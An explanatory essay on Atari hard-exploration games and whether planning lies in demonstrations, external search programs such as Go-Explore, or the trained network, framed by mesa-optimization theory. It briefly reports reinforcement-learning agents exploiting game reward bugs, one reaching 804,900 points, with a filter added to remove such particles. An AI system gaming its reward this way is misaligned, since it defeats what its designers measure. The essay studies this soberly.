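# Hard-exploration games and the location of planning: in the trained network or in the training algorithm

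## The games, the agents and what counts as planning

Montezuma's Revenge (1984) and Pitfall (1982) are platform games for the Atari 2600 console that became standard tests in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In Atari games the reward is the change in score. Most of these games give rewards often enough that a program making random moves soon finds actions worth repeating. Researchers call Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall hard-exploration games because random play almost never earns a reward in them, which leaves a learning program with little to learn from.

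Between 2018 and 2020, several methods succeeded at hard-exploration games. One trained a network from a recorded playthrough, another (Go-Explore) from routes that a search program had found, and a third (Agent57) with a family of exploratory policies. The resulting networks carry out long, exact sequences of moves that look planned. The search for a good route may have happened during training, with the network learning only the result, or the network may do some searching of its own while it plays. This difference matters for mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a model which itself searches for ways to reach an objective.

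### The two games

In Montezuma's Revenge the player steers an explorer, Panama Joe, through an underground Aztec pyramid full of skulls, snakes, ropes and locked doors. The Atari version has three levels of 24 rooms each, according to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016). The first points come from a key in the first room. To reach it, Joe goes down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. This takes about 70 decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). Joe then has to double back and use the key on one of two doors.

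Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as a product of five chances, one for each leg of the trip:

$$p(\text{key}) = p(\text{ladder 1}) \cdot p(\text{rope}) \cdot p(\text{ladder 2}) \cdot p(\text{skull}) \cdot p(\text{ladder 3})$$

Products like this shrink exponentially as legs are added. Their toy case is a cliff path of N states, each with one action that leads forward and one that leads over the edge. A random walker needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to reach the reward at the far end. They report that random actions in the real game earn a reward about once in half a million steps. Since $2^{19}$ is a little over half a million, the key is roughly as hard to reach as the end of a cliff path 19 states long. The trip takes about 70 decisions, so most of them must allow some error. A few, such as the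 jump over the skull, presumably account for most of the difficulty.

Half a million steps is few by the field's standards. DQN, the deep Q-network that reached human-level scores on many Atari games in 2015, usually trains for 200 million frames. At one decision every four frames, that is 50 million decisions, enough for a purely random player to pick up the key about a hundred times. Yet Bellemare and colleagues list an average DQN score of 0.02 after training of that length. Random play can reach the reward, but too rarely for DQN to learn from it, and the next reward is even further away. In their own experiments, a variant of DQN had entered two rooms after 50 million frames, while the same agent with an intrinsic reward, an extra training reward for reaching novel states, had entered fifteen.

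UCT, a tree-search algorithm, also fails on Montezuma's Revenge, even though it plans with a perfect simulator by trying out possible futures in the game emulator itself. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) notes that UCT scores 0 because the state space is too large to cover. The addition of planning therefore does not by itself explain why later methods succeeded.

Pitfall is harder. Pitfall Harry has twenty minutes to find 32 treasures scattered over 255 jungle screens, and he loses points for falling down holes or touching rolling logs. The rewards are therefore deceptive as well as sparse, because a beginner meets only penalties and learns from them to stop moving. Ecoffet and colleagues describe agents that stood still or paced near the start. Bellemare and colleagues report that a standard learner called A3C averaged about −9 points on Pitfall, while A3C with a bonus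 for exploring averaged about −156. The agent with the bonus probably scored lower because it ran into more logs and holes and still found no treasure.

Lintunen and Machado still count both games among the ten most challenging Atari games. To their knowledge, no agent that learns from a single stream of experience (one learner acting in one copy of the game) has ever finished Pitfall with a positive score, and their own agent did not either.

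### What a trained agent consists of

A policy is a function from what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In the systems discussed here, it is a neural network that takes recent screen images as input and outputs a joystick command. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine this function, and they stay fixed during ordinary testing. Some networks also have a recurrent state, a set of numbers carried over from one step to the next, which changes during play. An agent might need one in Pitfall, where many screens look almost identical but call for different actions. If the network made plans, a recurrent state could also carry them from step to step.

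The training is model-free, meaning that no component is designed to predict what the game will do next. The program takes actions, some partly at random, and adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. "Model-free" describes only the training method, so it does not settle whether a trained policy plans.

A program can save the Atari emulator's complete internal state and restore it later, so training can start from the middle of a game or return at once to a spot that took thousands of moves to reach. The emulated games are also deterministic, because the console had no source of randomness. The same button presses from the same start always give the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising them without looking at the screen.

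In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) measured how well an agent can score by memorising. They ran the Brute, an algorithm that records past play as a tree of histories and follows the best one found so far, with an occasional random move to look for a better one. On the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN 3,501. They then added sticky actions, which give the game a 0.25 probability at each step of ignoring the new command and repeating the previous action. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute's score dropped from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's barely changed.

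The collapse occurs because a memorised sequence that changes action twenty times has only a $0.75^{20}$ chance, about three in a thousand, of running exactly on schedule. An older test, which begins each game with a random number of idle steps up to thirty, is much weaker. It defeats any single memorised sequence, as Ecoffet and colleagues say, but the game stays deterministic afterwards, so a program can store a route for each of the thirty-one possible starts. Machado and colleagues warn that methods like the Brute still do well on this test.

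Sticky actions expose action sequences that are executed without regard to the screen, but not a policy that responds to the screen with a suitable action for each familiar situation. DQN's steady scores under sticky actions show that such a policy can tolerate the noise without comparing alternative futures.

### Fetching one key

The word "planning" covers at least three different things in discussions of these games, and the first key is enough to separate them.

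A person or a program has to find the route. Suppose a program tries thousands of button sequences, discards those that end at the skull and keeps one that ends with the key. This is search in the full sense, because the program generates alternatives and chooses among them by their outcomes. Search does not require a neural network, and Go-Explore's search phase used none. A person who plays with a rewind tool and undoes every mistake does much the same thing.

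Once the route has been found, the simplest way to store it is as a list of button presses, but the list is useless if the game departs from the recorded path. Training can turn the list into a policy that chooses an action for each situation, such as going down when on the rope or jumping when the skull is a certain distance away. This policy can handle a late jump or a skull slightly out of place, and anyone watching would think the agent was heading for the key on purpose. But the agent is following a learned route, and no computation compares jumping with waiting when it jumps.

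The remaining possibility is internal planning, in which the network compares routes while it acts. At the foot of the second ladder, it would compute one representation of jumping now and hitting the skull and another of waiting a moment and clearing it, then select the action with the better predicted result. This takes computation at every decision, but if somebody removed the second ladder, a network that compares futures might find another way down, whereas a learned route would fail unless training had covered that case.

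All three can leave Joe holding the key, so the score alone does not tell them apart.

DQN and its relatives are hard to classify. Their networks estimate the total future reward after each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This compares actions but not necessarily the futures they lead to, because training may simply have fitted the estimates to past returns, with no prediction of what follows each move. Choosing the highest estimate therefore does not by itself count here as internal planning. Whether there is internal planning depends on how the network computes the estimates, which is harder to find out.

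### Optimizers inside and outside the network

The AI safety vocabulary for this comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The training process meets this definition because it searches through possible weights for ones that earn more reward. They call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network also searches by some criterion, the network is a mesa-optimizer and its criterion is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion training found that worked well enough, and nobody writes it down. A network that does not search has no mesa-objective. Their neutral term,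 which covers networks that search and networks that don't, is "learned algorithm".

On this definition, good results don't show whether a system optimizes internally. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but optimizes nothing; the person who designed it did the optimizing. A learned route to the key would likewise work without optimizing anything. Another of their examples, TreeQN, fits the awkward case above. It is a Q-learning agent whose designers built a tree search into the computation of its action values, which makes it an optimizer by design. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a DQN agent with a sufficiently expressive network could in principle learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in.

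Some people would define the term by behaviour rather than mechanism. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger himself called optimization notoriously difficult to define and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as an alternative. Under that approach, one can legitimately treat a system as having goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well, so a policy that reliably fetches the key might qualify whatever its internals. The mechanistic definition is the useful one here because the question is where a computation takes place.

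The division into base and mesa-optimizers leaves out external search, which is prominent in these games. A program that searches the game for a route to the key is an optimizer by the definition above, but it is neither a base optimizer, since it searches through moves and game states rather than weights, nor a mesa-optimizer, since it runs outside the network. Such a program can supply all the foresight in a system, with none coming from the network.

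### Where the search could be

The planning may be in one of three places. It may be in the training procedure, if a person or a program found the route and training stored it in the network's weights. It may be in the network, if training on reward produced a policy that looks ahead on its own. Or it may require both the network and some outside machinery at play time. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Go-Explore that fits the third possibility while it explores. A program picks a destination from a stored list of visited places and gives the network a series of intermediate places to follow, and the network produces the joystick commands.

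Hardly anyone defends these answers under these names. The papers describe how their systems work and how they score, so readers mostly have to infer from the design where the search happens. The answer may also differ between systems.

The answers differ most plainly on what must be present at play time. A researcher can test this by removing the demonstration, the stored list of places, the saved emulator states and any program that picks goals, then letting the network play from the screen alone. If the score holds, the network did not need that machinery, and the third answer is wrong for that system. The test does not distinguish between the other two answers, since a network could keep its score with either a learned route or an internal planner.

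Changing the game is a better way to separate a learned route from planning, though not a clean one. A learned route should fail when a door moves or a ladder disappears, while a planner should sometimes recover. But a planner with a poor internal model of the game would also fail, and simple habits can carry over surprisingly far. Lintunen and Machado's agent learned skills when it had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. They then ran those skills, with no further learning, in rooms the agent had never entered. One skill kept moving left by way of ropes, and even used a rope-like pole. Both skills they tested avoided the skulls. Each skill takes the action with the highest learned value and is not designed to look ahead. Success in a new room is therefore weak evidence of planning unless the room requires a choice that no habit from training would get right.

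That leaves the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between screen and action. If a network compares routes, some of those numbers should represent places Joe has not yet reached, including places on routes he ends up not taking. Traces of a rejected route would be evidence of such a comparison, as would an experiment in which overwriting the represented route sends Joe down a different ladder. Reading the upcoming jump out of the activations would not be enough, because on a fixed route the jump can be predicted from Joe's current position.

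## Planning supplied by a demonstration

In July 2018, Salimans and Chen announced their Montezuma's Revenge agent on OpenAI's blog and divided the learner's task into two problems. The exploration problem is to find a sequence of actions that leads to reward, and the learning problem is to remember that sequence and adapt it to slightly different situations. A recording of a person playing the game lets the learner skip most of the exploration. If choosing the route is the part that takes planning, then the person who made the recording did the planning, and the network learned to carry it out.

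The scores of this period were due in large part to demonstrations. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that an agent with an exploration bonus averaged about 3,700 points on Montezuma's Revenge in 2016, and that the significant gains after that had come only from access to demonstrations.

### Learning the route from its end

Salimans and Chen recorded one playthrough, about 15 minutes long, that scores 71,500 points. They were novices at the game, and experts reach more than ten times that score unaided. They made the recording with a tool that runs the game backwards, which let them undo any mistake and try again, so the recording is already the product of a search.

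Their training method, the backward algorithm, turns the recording into a series of short lessons:

1. The program stores the recording as a sequence of emulator states, with the action and reward at each step, and sets a starting point near the end.
2. Each of 1,024 copies of the game loads a state at or slightly before the starting point. The program first feeds the network a short stretch of the recording, so that its memory of recent events is right, and leaves that stretch out of the training data.
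3. The network plays on from there. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the weights so that actions which led to a higher score become more likely.
4. The program counts how many attempts score at least as much as the demonstrator did over the same remaining part of the game. Once the share reaches 20%, it moves the starting point a little earlier.
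5. This continues until the starting point reaches the beginning of the game, where the network has to play the whole thing without help.

The demonstration gives the network places to start from and a score to match. The network doesn't have to copy the demonstrator's button presses, and PPO has to find every action again by trial and error. This is feasible because each lesson adds only a little to what the network can already do. In the first room, training begins with Joe right in front of the key, where a single jump earns the reward. Later lessons start him halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. When he starts in front of the skull, the network can already get the key from where a good jump lands him, so the reward follows quickly and PPO makes the jump more likely. The network doesn't have to represent that jumping the skull is worthwhile because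 there is a key beyond it.

Salimans and Chen describe moving the starting point gradually backwards through the demonstration as a form of dynamic programming. This technique, which planning programs also use, solves a long problem from its last step backwards and reuses the part already solved. Here, the code that chooses the starting points applies it along one path that a person had already picked. Hosu and Rebedea had started episodes from demonstration states two years earlier, but they did not move the start gradually backwards. Salimans and Chen found that they needed this gradual movement to get any benefit from the demonstration.

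The saving is easiest to calculate on the blind cliff walk, the path of N states with one safe action and one fatal action at each. Take N = 20. A player choosing at random gets all twenty choices right with probability $1/2^{20}$, so it needs about a million tries ($2^{20}$ = 1,048,576) to see the reward once. With a demonstration, the learner starts one step from the end and has a single two-way choice to make. Then it starts two steps from the end, where again only the first choice is new. One successful walk from every starting point takes

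$$1 + 2 + \dots + 20 = 210$$

steps. Wrong guesses and repeated practice add to this, but the total still grows in proportion to $N^2$, which is 400 for a path of this length. The demonstration has replaced one guess at twenty choices together with twenty separate guesses at one choice each.

Salimans and Chen ran the experiment with 20 random seeds for each setting. The amount of training needed did grow quadratically in N with the demonstration and exponentially without it. (Their blog post describes the growth with the demonstration as linear, possibly because the number of lessons is linear in N while the number of steps is quadratic.) The learner was a table with a separate entry for each state. It couldn't look ahead or apply what it learned in one state to another, but it still learned to walk the whole path. So success under the backward algorithm doesn't require a learner that can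 plan.

Montezuma's Revenge requires a network that can recognise situations from the screen, rather than a table. The network has to treat similar states alike, because its randomly varied actions almost never return it to the exact states in the recording, and it acts at a different frame rate from the recording. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames, or more than 26 years of play at the console's speed. The trained agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes, and much of its play mirrored the demonstration.

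The method was also unreliable. Some runs never converged, and Salimans and Chen had to tune the amount of randomness carefully, since too much caused the agent to make mistakes in long games and too little stopped it from learning. When Ecoffet and colleagues later applied the backward algorithm to single routes found by a search program, only 40% of their attempts worked, even though each route was a complete solution to the game.

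The human demonstrator contributes only during training. The trained network plays without the recording, so anything it learned from the demonstration is stored in its weights.

### Other ways to use a demonstration

Three other methods from 2017 and 2018 give the learner different parts of a playthrough, so they help show which part is responsible for the learner's success.

DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, introduced, uses the most. A person played each game a few times while the program logged the screens, actions and rewards. For Montezuma's Revenge this came to five episodes and 17,949 steps. The network trains on these logs alone for 750,000 updates before it plays at all, and the logs stay in its training data permanently. An extra term in the training objective pushes it towards the demonstrator's choices:

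$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\,[\,Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\,] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $a_E$ is the action the demonstrator took. The margin $l$ is 0.8 for every other action and zero for $a_E$, so the penalty disappears only when the network's estimate for the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 higher than its estimate for every alternative. The network therefore learns directly which action to take on the recorded route, but it has to learn on its own what to do after it strays and how to improve on the demonstrator. Hester and colleagues write that on the hardest games, demonstrations "can be used in place of smarter exploration".

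*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) presents Ape-X DQfD, which learns from recordings of the same size and scores. Ape-X DQfD drops the initial phase of study and instead fills a quarter of every training batch with demonstration steps, while 128 copies of the agent gather new experience. When Pohlen and colleagues removed the term that rewards agreement with the demonstrator, it made little difference, perhaps because they had applied the term only to the best recorded episode. Removing the demonstrations altogether badly hurt scores on games with sparse rewards, because the agent needed experience of the rewarding stretches of the game and would hardly ever have reached them alone.

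Pohlen and colleagues also say that their method extends the agent's "effective planning horizon" from 100 steps to 1,000. They raised the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, from 0.99 to 0.999. Distant rewards therefore count for more in the estimates that the network learns, but this does not imply that the network simulates a thousand steps, or any steps, when it acts.

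*Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) uses the least information from demonstrations. The researchers had only other people's videos, with no record of which buttons the players pressed. They first trained a network to predict how far apart in time two video frames are, and how far a frame is from a snippet of sound. This let them match screens across videos that differ in size and colour. They then placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along one video and gave the agent 0.5 points of extra reward whenever its screen matched the next checkpoint or the one after it.

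Since Aytar and colleagues count 9,000 frames as ten minutes, the checkpoints are about a second apart. They estimate that the first key is about 100 steps from the start, so an agent would collect about six small rewards on the way. The agent has to find the joystick moves that take it from each checkpoint to the next, but the player in the video has already decided where to go and in what order. Aytar and colleagues note that their agent learned to time its jumps over enemies better while still following the expert's path.

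| Method | What the demonstration supplies | What training has to find | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying alone (Hester's comparison) | Screens and actions | Nothing by trial and error | 576 | 183 |
| DQfD | Screens, actions and rewards | Recovery from mistakes, improvements | 4,740 | 51 |
| Ape-X DQfD | Screens, actions and rewards | Recovery from mistakes, improvements | 29,384 | 3,997 |
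| YouTube checkpoints | A series of screens to reach | All actions between checkpoints | 41,098 (58,175 in a revised version) | 76,813 (revised version) |
| Backward algorithm | Game states to start from, a score to match | All actions | 74,500 | Training failed |

The scores are not strictly comparable. The backward algorithm's 74,500 is the score of one trained agent with very little randomness, while the others are averages over many episodes with varied starts. But without demonstrations, the closest baselines scored almost nothing. Hester and colleagues' version of DQN averaged 0.1 points on Montezuma's Revenge and zero on Pitfall, and the learning algorithm that Aytar and colleagues used found no reward in either game until they added the checkpoints. With only the checkpoints and no game rewards, their agent averaged 37,233 on Montezuma's Revenge and 54,912 on Pitfall. An agent can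 therefore get far in both games just by following the order of places in someone else's video.

Having a route to follow is not enough to play well, though. A network trained only to copy recordings that all scored above 32,000 points scored 576. Small errors take the network into situations that the demonstrator never met, where it has no example to follow and makes more errors. DQfD and Ape-X DQfD learned from comparable recordings, but Ape-X DQfD scored six times as much on Montezuma's Revenge. These differences reflect how well each method learns from the recordings. They are compatible with the view that a person did the planning, as long as that view does not imply that the network merely copied.

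The methods differ more on Pitfall, where even Ape-X DQfD stayed below the 6,464 points of an average human player, although the best recording it learned from scored 47,821. Salimans and Chen could not find settings that got the backward algorithm through a whole demonstration. They suspect that Pitfall poses a harder vision problem, because they found it difficult to play themselves from the shrunken image the network receives. Ecoffet and colleagues point to memory, which an agent needs to tell similar screens apart. An agent that starts in the middle of a game during training has not seen the earlier rooms.

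The YouTube agent may have avoided some of this difficulty because its network does not have to store its place on the route. An outside program keeps track of the next two checkpoints, and the network receives the screen and two numbers that measure how close the agent is to them. The agent therefore still uses the video while it plays, unlike the one trained by the backward algorithm.

Training on a demonstration can leave an agent unable to recover when it strays from the demonstrated path. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge* (Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś, 2018) describes an agent trained on a Pitfall playthrough that gets a perfect score while staying above ground. When the agent fell to the lower level, it could not get back to the expert's path, whereas a person would look for a ladder. We would expect this failure from an agent that had learned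 a route, although a planner that knew nothing about the lower level might get stuck there too.

### Outscoring the demonstrator

Salimans and Chen's agent beat the demonstration by 3,000 points, which seems odd if the network only carries out a person's plan. It gained the points by picking up more diamonds along the way. A little over four minutes into its game, enough time has passed for a key to reappear in a place where Joe had already taken one, and the agent picks it up and continues differently from the demonstration. Nobody involved knew that the key could reappear, so no person could have planned that part of the route.

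The agent that Garmulewicz and colleagues trained on Montezuma's Revenge went further beyond its demonstrations. All 14 expert recordings stop within the game's first world, but the agent can continue playing in the second. It beat the best expert recording in 86% of its games in the best of six training runs, and in 16% in the median run. It occasionally exploited a previously unreported bug, reaching a top score of 804,900.

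These results show that the network isn't just replaying the demonstration, but they are much weaker evidence that it plans, because ordinary trial and error would produce the same discoveries. The backward algorithm requires only that the policy match the demonstrator's score from each starting point, in any way it can. PPO keeps some randomness in the actions, so over 26 years' worth of play, with a thousand copies of the game passing through the same rooms repeatedly, some attempts will reach the room when the key is back. If those attempts score more, training shifts the weights towards repeating them. Salimans and Chen don't say how their agent came upon the key, but trial and error could explain it without any foresight by the network, and could explain the extra diamonds even more easily.

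Finding a bug doesn't require foresight either. Ecoffet and colleagues' search program, which moves at random and contains no neural network, also found a little-known bug in Montezuma's Revenge that yields unlimited gems. Continuing to play in a new world is better evidence of flexibility, but habits such as climbing ladders and avoiding skulls could explain it where the new rooms resemble the old ones.

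This trial and error seems to be a kind of planning, since it is a search among alternatives, but it happens during training, where PPO compares attempts by changing the weights. Hubinger and colleagues call a training algorithm in this role the base optimizer. By the time the trained agent reaches the reappeared key, the alternatives have already been tried and the weights make the better one more likely. Internal planning would require the network to compare them again at that point.

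The person chose the route, but the training process also improved it nearby. The demonstration limits these improvements because random variation around a route mostly finds things close to it. In Salimans and Chen's case, the gain was about 4% of the score and three minutes of playing time. Ecoffet and colleagues observe that the 71,500-point demonstration never completes the game's third level, and they attribute the agent's failure to reach later levels to this.

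None of this rules out a planner inside the network. PPO reinforces actions that lead to reward, however the network chose them, so a network that compared possible futures could also have succeeded at every stage of training. A test for planning would need a situation that the network could not have learned to handle by trial and error, such as a key in a room where none appeared during training. If the agent left its usual path to fetch the key and then used it on a suitable door, that behavior would be hard to explain as a learned route. Salimans and Chen report no experiment of this kind.

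The argument that the demonstrator supplies the planning also depends on the game being the same each time. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) built eight tasks in which the starting conditions vary widely and the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Their agent, R2D3, learned several of the tasks with the help of demonstrations, while other methods, including some that also used demonstrations, did not succeed even once in tens of billions of steps. When starting conditions vary that much, no single recorded route is enough. The demonstrator can show what sort of thing to do, but the network has to adapt it to situations the demonstrator never faced, either through flexible habits or by working out the consequences as it goes.

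## Planning done by the training program: Go-Explore

Go-Explore replaces the human demonstrator with a search program. In the first phase, exploration, the program looks for high-scoring routes through the game. In the second phase, robustification, the backward algorithm trains a network on the routes the program found, so that the network can play well even when the game behaves slightly differently each time.

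Go-Explore is the strongest case for locating the planning outside the network, because it explores without a policy network. The program returns to places it has visited by restoring saved emulator states, then presses buttons at random. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues still found routes this way that outscored the average human player in all 55 Atari games they tried. Any foresight in those routes came from the program's code and the people who wrote it.

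### Detachment and derailment

By 2019, the best agents trained with an intrinsic reward for novelty averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge. None had scored above zero on Pitfall without a human demonstration, at least in tests with some randomness. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected two faults in how these agents explored, which they named detachment and derailment.

Detachment happens when an agent loses track of a promising area before it has finished exploring it. With novelty rewards, the agent receives less each time it visits the same state. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, wanders into the east maze by chance and explores all of that. By then the network has probably forgotten how to get to the unexplored half of the west maze, because training on new experience tends to overwrite what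 a network learned earlier. The agent can't easily relearn the way either, because it no longer receives a novelty reward for following that path.

Derailment happens when an agent has found a promising state but keeps failing to get back to it. Most agents explore by mixing random actions into everything they do, including the trip back to a familiar place. Suppose an agent has to make 70 correct decisions in a row and replaces 5% of its decisions with random ones. It completes the trip without a random action only about 3% of the time ($0.95^{70}$). Lowering the rate to 1% raises this to about 50%, but then the agent hardly explores once it arrives. Some random actions do no harm, so the agent fails less often than these figures imply, but the problem gets worse as routes get longer.

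The best evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that has to put an object on a shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues report that an agent with novelty rewards never did this in two billion frames, while Go-Explore's search reliably succeeded within 20 million. In all 20 of the agent's runs that they analysed, the arm touched the object and grasped it at least once. But in 18 of those runs, it touched the object at least ten times as often as it grasped it, even though grasping was rare enough to earn some of the highest novelty rewards. This fits derailment, although grasping is also harder than touching.

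### The archive

Go-Explore addresses both problems by keeping a list of the places it has visited, the archive, and by separating the return trip from the exploring. The archive begins with one entry, the start of the game. The program then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive at random, with some cells more likely than others. A cell is a group of similar game states that the archive treats as one place.
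2. It restores the emulator state saved with that cell, so it arrives at once and without error.
3. It takes 100 random actions. Each time, it repeats the previous action with 95% probability and otherwise draws a new one.
4. It works out which cell each screen along the way belongs to.
5. It adds any new cell to the archive, together with the emulator state, the score and the full list of actions leading there from the start of the game. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer actions, the new route replaces the old one.

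Under the 95% rule, a burst of 100 actions lasts just under seven seconds and contains only about six new random choices on average, so Joe tends to run one way for a while instead of jittering in place.

Each burst only needs to make a little progress, because the archive keeps every partial success. Suppose a route has five legs and a burst completes any given leg one time in ten. A player who had to complete all five in a row would succeed once in $10^5$ = 100,000 attempts. A program that saves its progress after each leg needs about 5 × 10 = 50 bursts, plus those it starts from cells that lead nowhere. The backward algorithm reduces the number of attempts in a similar way when it trains a network, but it needs a finished route to work along, whereas Go-Explore does so while still looking for the route.

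The division into cells has a large effect on how well this works. If every slightly different screen counted as a new place, the archive would fill up with near-copies of one room. If too many screens shared a cell, the program would miss the fact that it had got somewhere new. In 2019 the program simply shrank each screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels with eight shades. The 2021 version adjusts the width, the height and the number of shades as the search goes on. It tries out settings on a sample of recent screens and keeps those with the highest value of

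$$O = \frac{H_n(p)}{\sqrt{|n/T - 1| + 1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells the settings produce and $T$ is the target number. $H_n(p)$ measures how evenly the screens spread over the cells, and equals 1 when the spread is perfectly even. Settings that produce the target number of equally full cells score 1, and settings that produce twice as many score $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Go-Explore uses this short formula to determine which differences between screens matter, which a network would have to learn in many other systems.

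Whether this counts as planning is debatable. The program learns what an action does by performing it in the emulator and observing the result, not by predicting it. It also doesn't combine routes. When it finds a better way to a cell, it leaves the routes that continue from that cell unchanged, because a cell covers many slightly different states and the rest of the route might no longer work. But it compares routes by where they lead and how much they score, and keeps the better ones, which makes it a search in the full sense even though each move is random.

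The output is a list of button presses that works only if the game repeats exactly, so a network still has to learn to play.

### Choosing where to search next

Since the moves are random, most of the direction in the search comes from the choice of cell. In the basic version, the probability of choosing a cell is proportional to the weight

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C_{\text{seen}} + 1}}$$

where $C_{\text{seen}}$ is the number of bursts that have passed through the cell. A cell seen 3 times has weight 0.5 and a cell seen 99 times has weight 0.1, so the program mostly goes back to places it has rarely visited.

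Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version with knowledge of the game. Its cells record the player's position and room and, for Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys in hand. Small hand-written routines read this information off the screen. For Montezuma's Revenge, the weight becomes

$$0.1^{\,L-l}\left(W + \frac{2-h}{10} + k\right)$$

Here $l$ is the cell's level and $L$ is the highest level in the archive, so a cell's weight falls by a factor of ten for each level it is below $L$. The term $h$ is the number of the cell's two horizontal neighbours that are already in the archive. The bonus $k$ is 1 if no other cell at the same location holds more keys, and 0 otherwise.

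A cell one level behind the frontier, seen 3 times, with one known neighbour and no key bonus, has weight 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.06. A cell on the frontier level, seen 99 times, with no known neighbours and the key bonus, has weight 1 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 1) = 1.3. The program will choose the frontier cell about 22 times as often. Under the basic weight, it would have chosen the first cell five times as often, because the search has seen that cell less.

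The extra terms reverse the preference because they encode people's knowledge that keys open doors and that later levels lie further along. Some of the planning in this version therefore comes from its programmers, much as it came from the human player in a demonstration. Ecoffet and colleagues found that taking neighbours into account helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, but that no comparable weight made a substantial difference in Pitfall.

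Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, changed only how Go-Explore chooses cells, by adding one term to the selection weight. The term favours cells on the edge of an unvisited region that the archive surrounds, such as a closed chamber that the agent has walked all the way around. In 189 test worlds containing chambers, mazes and bottlenecks, the search found the goal in 167 with the extra term and 152 without it. Where both versions succeeded, the median number of steps fell from 186,000 to 126,000. PPO, which learns a policy but keeps no archive, found the goal in 3 worlds with the same number of steps. Both versions of the search took uniformly random actions, so the improvement came entirely from choosing better places to start.

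In Montezuma's Revenge, Carlson found that the term made no difference to the score, because the search seldom surrounds a room without having entered it. In five of the six cases where this happened, the search entered the room sooner than the same run without the term.

### Searching with a population

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, get much higher scores without an archive of cells. Their method, GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty), runs 128 copies of the game at once, called particles, in four groups of 32. On Montezuma's Revenge, each particle picks a random action and repeats it for 5 to 15 decisions, with a 20% chance at each decision of playing some random action instead.

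When a particle loses a life, the program replaces it with a clone of the group's winner, the surviving particle with the highest score. Ties are common when rewards are this rare, and the program breaks them by choosing the particle in the most novel state. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group continues from the winner's position. If all the particles in a group die in the same round, the program sends each of them back one to three rounds. A group whose best score falls behind the overall best jumps to the overall winner's position.

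Mhammedi and Cohan use an artificial example to show why cloning survivors can help so much. Suppose a path has $D$ junctions, each with one branch that continues towards the goal and one that leads into a trap. Inside a trap, two thirds of the branches at every step are dead ends. As on the cliff path, a single random walker gets through all $D$ junctions with probability $1/2^D$.

Now let $x$ be the share of a population that is still on the right path. At the next junction, half of these particles stay on it and half enter a trap, but all of them survive the step. Only a third of the particles already in traps survive. Once clones have filled the gaps, the share on the right path is

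$$x' = \frac{x/2}{x + (1-x)/3} = \frac{3x}{2(1+2x)}$$

The share of particles still on the right path starts at 1, falls to 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, and levels off at 1/4. In a group of 32, about eight would on average still be on the right path, however long it is, without the program having to identify that path.

Cloning survivors works because wrong turns are deadly. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, Joe can also stand safely in a corner forever, and cloning doesn't prevent that, so progress depends on favoring novel states. When Mhammedi and Cohan picked winners at random from the survivors, the search did not complete even the first level.

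GowU uses neural networks to measure novelty. One network has fixed random weights, and another learns to predict its output on the screens that particles have visited. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens, so a large error indicates a novel state. But these networks never choose an action, and the final agent doesn't contain them. People also supplied a few game-specific rules. In Pitfall, any loss of points counts as death, and the clock doesn't run during the search. In Montezuma's Revenge, a check removes particles that exploit a reward bug.

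Mhammedi and Cohan call GowU a "purely training-time procedure". Its search ends before the final agent takes its first action. They contrast it with Monte Carlo tree search (the family of planning algorithms that includes UCT), which uses what it learned in training to keep searching while the agent plays.

### From routes to a network

Both methods use the backward algorithm to train a network on the routes, with sticky actions switched on. Ecoffet and colleagues changed the algorithm to train one network on ten routes, each from a separate search. Training on a single route had often failed, but in 2019 all five of their attempts with ten routes succeeded.

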